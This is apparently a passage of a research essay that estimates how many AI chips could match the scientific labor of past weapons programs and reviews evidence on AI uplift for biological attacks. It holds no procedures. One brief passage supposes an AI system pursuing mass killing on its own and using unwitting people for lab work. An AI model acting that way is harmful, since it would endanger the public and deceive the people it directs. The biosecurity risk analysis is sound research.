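| 2001 letters | 1, if the FBI was right | 1 | Unknown | Five deaths | Disputed |

The programs in the table did such different things that a single range for all of them, from one person to 125,000, is useless. Those that built a working nuclear weapon used between about 5,000 and 220,000 person-years, counting South Africa's probable enrichment staff. The larger figure is about 40 times the smaller, and the smaller one leaves out construction and foreign help.

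Attacks that killed between about five and 15 people used anywhere from one experienced insider to perhaps 200 person-years of labor. The table has no small program that killed thousands of people in one attack, and only the Soviet Union plausibly had a biological capability on that scale. Its program used hundreds of thousands of person-years, an upper limit too loose to rule out almost any estimate. The historical record therefore can't show whether a biological weapon of that kind would take 50 people or 5,000.

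The table gives some reason to doubt that staff size determines results. Iraq had about as many scientists as the Manhattan Project and employed them for longer, but failed, while South Africa succeeded with a much smaller staff. Money, time, industry, management and goals also varied, and nine cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor.

### Why attacks have been rare

If a few trained people can do so much damage, we would expect more attacks than there have been. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history.

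One explanation for the rarity of biological attacks is that very few people want to carry them out. Another is that those who do want to kill usually have better options, since guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed specialists with decades of laboratory experience, who described biological weapons as hard to make, aim, time or control. Olvera adds that AI also makes gun and bomb attacks easier to plan, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers.

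The third explanation is that few people have the ability. Olvera asked two experts to estimate how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation started from about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students and, after allowing for skills and equipment, estimated 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started from a larger population but made stricter assumptions about expertise and unsupervised laboratory access, and estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

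The rarity of attacks can't show which of them is right. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a million would carry out an attack. The expected number of attackers would be 0.00007 among 70 capable people and 0.03 among 30,000. We would expect almost no attacks in either case, so the historical record would look the same whether 70 people had the ability or 30,000 did.

If an AI model gave 100 million people the same ability, 100 of them would become attackers at the same invented rate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in an essay that Transformer quotes. He worries that many people may have the motive to kill on a large scale and lack only the skill, which AI could supply. On this view, the training that an attacker needs has protected the public partly by keeping the skill from the people most likely to misuse it.

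Aum is the main evidence on the other side. Its leaders had the motive, the money and some trained scientists, and they still failed repeatedly with biological weapons, so at least in that case the difficulty of the work was a barrier. One group's failure can't show how high the barrier is, or how much of it AI could remove.

The shortage of willing people would not protect against an AI system that itself pursued mass killing either, a possibility Olvera mentions alongside human attackers. Such a system would not need a scientist with a motive, though it might still need people to do its laboratory work, knowingly or not.

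## Converting workers into AI copies and chips

Once an analyst has a figure for a program's cognitive labor, however rough, the next step is to find how many chips could supply the same amount of work. Published estimates start from the other end, with the chips a developer already owns, and use one division:

worker-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per human worker-day

The number of tokens generated depends on hardware, and analysts can estimate it to within a factor of ten or so. The number of tokens that correspond to a worker's day is harder to estimate, because human work isn't measured in tokens.

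### Epoch AI's 7 million workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI owned computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of it, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. Chips in service rarely reach their rated speed, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.

Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used 50 to 300 billion of its internal numbers to produce each token. At two operations per number, a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

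Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the models through their own software might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The two results are reassuringly close, though one depends on a guess about the size of GPT-5 and the other on a guess about the length of a message.

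Epoch AI converted a worker's day into tokens using the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token of human thought is worth one GPT-5 token, and there is no particular reason it should be. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

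The better method is to measure how many tokens a model needs to finish a piece of work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

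Epoch AI's final estimate, which combines both methods, is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies that one worker's daily output equals about 2.7 million tokens and that each chip does the work of about 15 people.

### Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues applied the same division to AI research in September 2026. They estimated OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. They counted a researcher's day as 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

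Chan and colleagues adopted Epoch AI's method, and their figure for OpenAI's capacity is close to Epoch AI's, so their estimate isn't independent support for Epoch AI's figure. They add a measurement taken on research tasks instead of general software work. However, the average counts everything the models wrote in the time available, so it equals the amount of model output needed to match a researcher's day of work only if the models' results were as good as a researcher's.

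### Dividing by the brain

Some earlier estimates divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of using tokens. A common guess is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. On that basis, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI describes the brain figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million workers is only 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure of 100,000. The factor of 500 may come from using the average of Epoch AI's distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the distribution is lognormal, its average is about 50 million workers, or 500 times 100,000. This explanation is a guess. The comparison with the median is more useful.

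The gap is smaller still, because the brain method compares chips that run around the clock with brains that do the same. A person who works eight hours a day uses only a third of the brain's daily operations for work. Correcting for this triples the estimate to about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

Most of the remaining gap comes from assuming that AI needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. At 380 words a minute, a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 10¹⁴ operations per token of thought. GPT-5 uses 200 to 1,200 times fewer by Epoch AI's figures, though it needs more tokens than a person for many tasks, which offsets some of the difference. Nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten, so this method is best treated as a pessimistic check on the other two.

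### Ten thousand scientists

Ten thousand is a convenient number to convert, since it is the upper estimate for the scientists on the Manhattan Project.

At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens a day per researcher, 10,000 researchers are equivalent to 5 billion tokens a day. That is 0.05% of the 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could generate, or between 0.005% and 0.5% with the tenfold allowance for error. If generating those 10 trillion tokens takes 480,000 chips, matching 10,000 researchers takes about 240 chips, with a range of 24 to 2,400.

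On Epoch AI's median estimate, 480,000 chips can do the work of 7 million people, so matching 10,000 workers would take about 700 chips. The ends of its interval give 16 and 12,000 chips. The brain method gives about 41,000 chips, or 48,000 using Epoch AI's rounded figure of 100,000 workers. Correcting for an eight-hour day reduces the 41,000 to about 14,000.

The number of AI copies is separate from these figures. At a few dozen chips per copy, 700 chips can run around 20 copies, each doing the work of about 500 scientists.

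The size of one copy also sets a minimum number of chips. Epoch AI's low figure of 16 chips might not be enough to load one leading model, so it may be too low to take literally. Smaller models need fewer chips. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) describe how their company, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron, ran GLM-5.2 on four Nvidia B200 chips, or about ten H100-equivalents. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, and in mid-2026 it scored a few points below the best American models on a general index of ability.

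### The three programs in chips

The table applies the same arithmetic to each program's skilled staff. It gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to match the staff working at one time, with ranges in brackets. The figures for Chan and colleagues again assume that 480,000 chips produce 10 trillion tokens a day.

| Staff | People at once | Chan and colleagues | Epoch AI | Brain method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
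| Manhattan Project, scientists | 5,000 | 120 (12–1,200) | 340 (8–6,000) | 21,000 |
| Manhattan Project, with engineers, managers and office staff | 12,000 | 290 (29–2,900) | 820 (19–14,000) | 50,000 |
| Biopreparat, scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 220 (22–2,200) | 620 (14–11,000) | 37,000 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, five chemists | 5 | 0.1 (0.01–1) | 0.3 (0.01–6) | 21 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, all chemical weapons staff | 100 | 2 (0.2–24) | 7 (0.2–120) | 410 |

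These counts overstate the labor that AI could replace, because they include scientists' lab work and, in Aum's staff of 100, the work of builders and helpers.

For the two state programs, the conversion is much more uncertain than the headcount. Counting engineers and managers raises the Manhattan Project's figure by a factor of 2.4, while Epoch AI's interval for the conversion spans a factor of 750. A better measurement of tokens per worker-day would therefore narrow the estimate far more than further archival research on headcounts.

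The conversion hardly matters for Aum, because both token methods equate its whole chemical staff to fewer chips than the few dozen needed to run one copy of a leading model. By this measure, any group able to run such a model would already have more cognitive labor than Aum's chemists supplied, but most of it would go unused unless the group had more work of that kind to do.

Biopreparat's row looks similar to the Manhattan Project's only because it shows staff at one time, not total labor. Biopreparat's scientists may have spent 40,000 to 81,000 person-years on weapons. Doing that much work in three years would take 13,000 to 27,000 worker-equivalents at once, or 900 to 1,900 chips at Epoch AI's median estimate of worker-equivalents per chip. This assumes the work could be sped up that much.

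### What agents used in 2026

Both token estimates depend on tests or on the speed of thought. By 2026, companies had also recorded how many tokens AI *agents* consume in ordinary use. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes.

An agent reads far more than it writes because at every step it sends the model the whole history of the task, including every file it has opened. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and found that the median request sent about 400 times as many tokens as it got back. Most of this input is *cached*, meaning the provider has saved the results of processing it and can reuse them. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists cached tokens separately because they cost about a tenth as much as new input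 and don't represent a comparable amount of computing.

A headline figure of billions of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent did. Output tokens are the right comparison for the estimates by Epoch AI and by Chan and colleagues, which include only generated tokens.

Peng and colleagues tracked the token use of one developer who worked with Claude for 28 days in May and June 2026. Claude generated 20.2 million tokens, or about 720,000 a day, and reread 15.2 billion cached tokens. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research ability, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 generated 1.87 million tokens on work that took experts with doctorates about 39 hours. In *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can match results published in the *Nature* family of journals, Claude Opus 4.7 generated about 179,000 tokens per task.

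| Source | Output tokens | Input tokens, mostly cached | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 720,000 | 547 million | One developer's average day, weekends included |
| *EpiBench* | 380,000 | 7.3 million | One expert's eight-hour day |
| *NatureBench* | 179,000 | 24 million | One research task, human time unknown |

Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens a day looks about right against these figures, and Epoch AI's implied 2.7 million looks high. But none of the three shows an agent replacing a person. The developer in Peng and colleagues' study was working too, and Kimi-K2.5 succeeded much less often than the experts.

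### Why output alone understates the chips

Cached input is cheap per token, but agents use so much of it that it makes up a large part of the bill. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests agents on searching scanned financial records. At its October 2026 prices, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. An average attempt cost $1.56, of which output accounted for about 32 cents (21%) and cached input for 46 cents. Most of the rest went on saving new text to the cache.

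Output was also about 21% of the cost in *NatureBench*. For Peng and colleagues' developer, whose agent reread its history tens of thousands of times, output was about 6%. The full cost of running an agent was therefore about 5 to 17 times the cost of its output.

If prices roughly follow the computing that each kind of token takes, the chip counts need a similar correction. Multiplying Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens by 5 gives the equivalent of 2.5 million output tokens a day, and multiplying the developer's 720,000 by 17 gives about 12 million. Epoch AI estimates that a chip produces about 40 million tokens a day, so 10,000 workers would take about 600 to 3,000 chips.

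That range is narrower than Epoch AI's 16 to 12,000 and includes its central figure of 700. It makes the lowest estimates look implausible for work that agents do today. The correction is rough, because companies set prices partly for commercial reasons and because rereading cached text relies more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic.

### Spending per researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

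Peng and colleagues' developer paid an average of $0.57 per million tokens of all kinds. At that price and the same mix, $600 buys about a billion tokens, including 1.4 million of output. That output is nearly three times Chan and colleagues' central figure but well within their range. At the same rate, $7,000 buys about 16 million output tokens, which is above their range. Researchers who spend that much usually run several agents at once, so the figure doesn't represent one person's day of work.

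OpenAI also calculated that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday here means eight hours in which an agent was running, so the ratio doesn't measure worker-equivalents. In eight hours, an agent can do work that would take a person one hour or twenty.

Token use is a poor measure of work done. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as the engineer at the 10th. When an engineer doubled their own use from one week to another, they submitted only about 10% more changes to the company's code. Agents' token use also varies on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 programming problems four times each and found that two runs on one problem could differ up to 30-fold in tokens.

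They also compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a person, and found only a weak relationship. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Tokens per worker-day therefore depends on the task, the model and the person in charge, and better measurement would not reduce it to a constant. Like a weapons program's headcount, recorded token use is also not the minimum the work required, since people with cheap access to agents have little reason to economize.

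### Nights and weekends

A person works about eight hours a day, while a chip can work 24. The token formula already accounts for this, because it divides the tokens the chips produce in a full day by the tokens in an eight-hour shift.

The chip counts above don't allow for weekends and holidays. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 250 eight-hour days a year, while chips can run all 365. For a staff on ordinary hours, these counts are too high by almost half. For the Manhattan Project they are nearly right, because a 54-hour week comes to about 340 eight-hour days a year.

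Agents can also write faster than a person can think. The hosted version of Claude Opus 4.8 produced 66 tokens a second in mid-2026, so one agent could write 500,000 tokens, Chan and colleagues' figure for a researcher-day, in about two hours. If it never had to wait for a program to finish or a person to answer, it could write 11 researcher-days of text in 24 hours.

Few people keep agents that busy. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running day and night. The median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

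### Falling cost

Each chip count in this section holds only for a particular time, because the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for its GPT-3.5 model. Less than three years later, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a faster model with better scores cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold drop. Chan and colleagues cite research that found prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability.

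If the number of chips needed for a given level of ability fell 9-fold a year, 700 chips would become about 80 after one year and 9 after two. The actual decline is likely to be slower, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't reduce a count in H100-equivalents. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall in price to better software, which does reduce the count. The count can't fall below the number of chips needed to run one copy, though smaller models keep lowering that minimum.

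The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3.5 did in 2022, but is far more capable. Anthropic estimates that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of average prices that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September.

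Epoch AI's count of 480,000 chips is also out of date. A later Epoch AI analysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so 10,000 scientists would take up even less than 0.05% of a leading developer's capacity. They would still need the same number of chips, and for anyone who isn't a leading developer, that number matters more than the share.

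### Whether the AI can do the work

These figures hold only if an AI that can do the task needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If expert-level systems needed ten times as much, every chip count based on Chan and colleagues' figure would rise tenfold.

For computer work, the assumption that AI can do the task is much closer to true than when Epoch AI made its estimate. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

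The conversion leaves out that help, which some users would find harder to supply than others. OpenAI's researchers can see when an agent has gone wrong because they could have done the task themselves. A group using AI in place of experts it lacks would be less able to notice mistakes, so its agents would probably achieve less with the same number of tokens.

The measurements also come mostly from programming and AI research, where an agent can often check its own work by running it. Nobody appears to have measured how many tokens it takes to match a day's work by an engineer planning a chemical plant or a manager like Groves choosing contractors. Those jobs made up a large part of the Manhattan Project's cognitive labor, and a token rate taken from programming might be far too high or too low for them.

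Failed attempts use tokens too. If a model succeeds half the time and someone can recognize the failures, each finished task takes two attempts on average, and the number of chips needed doubles. If the model can't do the task at all, more chips don't help. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on 100 problems they all failed than on the problems they all solved, often because they kept rereading and rewriting the same files.

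## Work that needs hands, materials and practice

Weapons programs have needed manual labor and skills learned through hands-on practice, as well as scientific thinking. The Manhattan Project ran short of electricians, machinists and toolmakers, and Aum's biological program kept failing although the group had money and trained scientists. A few hundred chips may match the thinking of 10,000 scientists, but they would help a weapons program only if it lacked that kind of thinking.

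### Knowledge that instructions leave out

The best-known argument about such skill in weapons work is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, where MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing a bomb depends on knowledge that exists only in people. In their definitions, quoted by Physics Today, explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send, while tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how they do it.

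If every experienced weapons designer died without training a successor, a later generation would still have the physics textbooks but would have to repeat much of the original learning. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in that sense.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes historical evidence about how hard the bomb was to design and copy. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans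 had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, and it too took longer than the Americans had.

The Soviet delay is weak evidence on its own. The Soviets spent part of the four years producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so nobody can say how much of the time went on relearning skills. The Livermore experiment also supports the opposite conclusion, though its physicists produced only a paper design. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their findings don't rule out people willing to take short cuts building a crude device fairly quickly.

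Some tacit knowledge is judgment rather than manual skill. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer simulations, some with up to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgment. Designers exercise that judgment at a desk, so it counts as cognitive labor even though nobody has written it down. Language models learn largely from examples, so they may pick up some judgment that no expert has stated as a rule. They are less likely to do so in fields with few public examples, such as weapons design.

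Writers on biological weapons have made similar arguments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains Biopreparat's poor results partly in terms of tacit knowledge, and Danzig's account of Aum also relies partly on it. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has since eroded part of this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, go further by dividing tacit knowledge into separate skills and estimating how long a beginner needs to learn each one.

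| Laboratory skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgment in the last rows is a real barrier, but they argue that the skills in the first rows are a weak barrier, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. They think the simplest dangerous projects need only these basic skills. The state programs suggest that an arsenal needs more, since trained virologists at Vector took about five years to learn weapons work.

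### What remains when AI does the thinking

If AI had done all of the Manhattan Project's cognitive labor, 16% of the total by the higher estimate, the project would still have needed about 185,000 of its 220,000 person-years. Its peak staff would have fallen only from 125,000 to about 105,000, and more chips would not have reduced it further. At Biopreparat, replacing all 9,000 scientists and engineers would have left 23,000 of the 32,000 employees Alibek counted, although some of those were managers and clerks whose work AI might also do. Replacing Aum's chemists would have removed only a handful of people from a chemical staff of up to 100.

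*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a journal published by the CIA, gives a partial list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons. The list includes physicists, chemists, computing power and specialists in materials and electronics, and AI could supply some of that. It also includes fissile material, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a huge construction project. AI could help with the planning, but someone would still have to provide the money and do the building.

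Subtracting the thinking jobs from a program's headcount may overstate the labor that would remain, because better thinking can also reduce manual work. The Manhattan Project would have needed less of it if Groves had known to build only the plutonium plants.

An AI headcount therefore can't be compared directly with a human one. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 1,000 chips do the work of about 15,000 people. A group with 1,000 chips and ten laboratory workers could produce as much analysis as 15,000 people, but only as much laboratory work as ten people with excellent advice.

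### The case that the barrier is overstated

AI could get physical work done by instructing members of a group, hiring workers, or controlling laboratory robots. Hiring is the least new of these, since the Manhattan Project and Aum both relied on people who did not know what they were making. But hired workers need wages, could reveal the project, and count toward the headcount. Instruction could change the headcount more, because it might let a few beginners do work that otherwise requires people with years of training.

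Brent and McKelvey make the strongest claim of this kind in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND Corporation, 2025). They argue that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. In their view, an analyst can break it into separate capabilities, and AI models can give guidance on each in words.

Brent and McKelvey base part of their case on a historical example, Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training, relying mostly on online sources. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) recounts, he had to solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey judge his chemical work more complex than the laboratory manipulations needed to work with animal viruses.

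The case shows that one determined amateur could learn a difficult technical task alone, but not how often amateurs succeed. Extending it from chemistry to biology is also open to dispute, since Danzig thought chemists can rely on written knowledge more than biologists can.

Brent and McKelvey also base their case on a test of three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They questioned the models about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. The test covered only the text of the guidance. A beginner may still misunderstand accurate guidance, carry it out badly, or fail to notice when a model is wrong, and only a trial with people can measure how often that happens.

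### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025 AI models were doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI models also help beginners with work done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them.

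*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for laboratory work. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the randomized trial. The few earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group used the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

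The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the stages of more dangerous work. The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

With only nine successes, the trial could not measure small differences. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The other results slightly favor AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one of them, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also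 pooled the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped.

Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

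The trial supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than 90% of the beginners who took part failed, even though they had equipment and materials that a real group would have to obtain. But five people with almost no training succeeded without AI in 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The trial's low success rates could reflect beginners' clumsiness, or the AI might have given them the wrong plan. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They and a colleague reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Before starting at the bench, participants had to make choices that required only a computer.

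Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 of those finished the task. Their notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 had worked from a correct plan, so the success rate among people with a correct plan was 41%. The original study had counted 56 as having chosen correctly, which put the rate at 21% and suggested that most had failed at the bench. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a planning mistake, and the models had often given wrong advice.

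That is good evidence that some of the apparent lack of hands-on skill was a lack of good thinking, which better AI could supply. If all 60 had started from a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the bench. It also covers only one task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates what current AI would add. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the size of the difference is unknown.

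Newer written tests show that models are improving but still have weaknesses. *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would try first. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting the messy raw data of routine experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI also lists areas where models still fall short. Both tests measure judgment on a screen, so neither can replace another laboratory trial.

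The Active Site trial also involved only beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have laboratory skills, so better plans could help them more than they helped undergraduates. There appears to be no comparable laboratory trial with experienced scientists. Such a trial would need to include people like Aum's virologist, who worked outside his own branch of biology.

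### Laboratories that AI directs

Robots offer a way to do without trained hands. The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). OpenAI connected GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to an automated laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs remotely through software. GPT-5 designed each batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a common test protein and cut the cost of producing it by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

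Automated laboratories can run thousands of such reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, according to OpenAI. Robots can therefore replace much of the skilled manual labor in this kind of work. But people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures, and *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) credits the scientists along with the model. The result also covers only one protein in one system, and the robots belonged to a company that had already paid to build the laboratory.

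In 2026, robots were still far from general laboratory skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI's ability to answer questions about a type of microscope did not reliably carry over to operating one. It also notes that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, had to correct its published claims in January 2026 about how new the materials were and how well the synthesis had worked.

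*LabVLA* (June 2026) presents a model that controls laboratory robots and proposes four levels of competence, from apprentice to scientist. The model can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but the paper describes a substantial gap between those results and a system that could be trusted with a real experiment. *LabEvolver* (July 2026) got further by running its robot in a real laboratory and letting it learn from experience. The paper says the system still depends on skills and safety rules that people designed, which may limit it in unfamiliar situations.

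These systems mix, measure and move small samples, but they don't help build or run a factory. They would reduce headcount most in programs short of labor for repetitive testing, provided the group could get access to the machines.

### From a trial result to a risk estimate

A trial can show how many more people AI enables to do a task. It can't show how many attacks would follow, because most people who could do the work never would. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to get from one to the other. Righetti, a researcher at the research organization GovAI who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He divides the risk into six quantities:

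- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- what share of attacks would grow into an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

He estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He draws on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

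To see what AI might change, Righetti supposes that future models pass two thresholds. They would raise the share of people with science degrees who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points in a randomized trial, from about 1% to 11%, and help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. He assumes no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave their own estimates. The table shows central values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

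| Estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without the AI advance | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with it | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, without the AI advance | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with it | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out the work rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thinks are less likely to try. He estimates that if AI also helped identify new dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be 50,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

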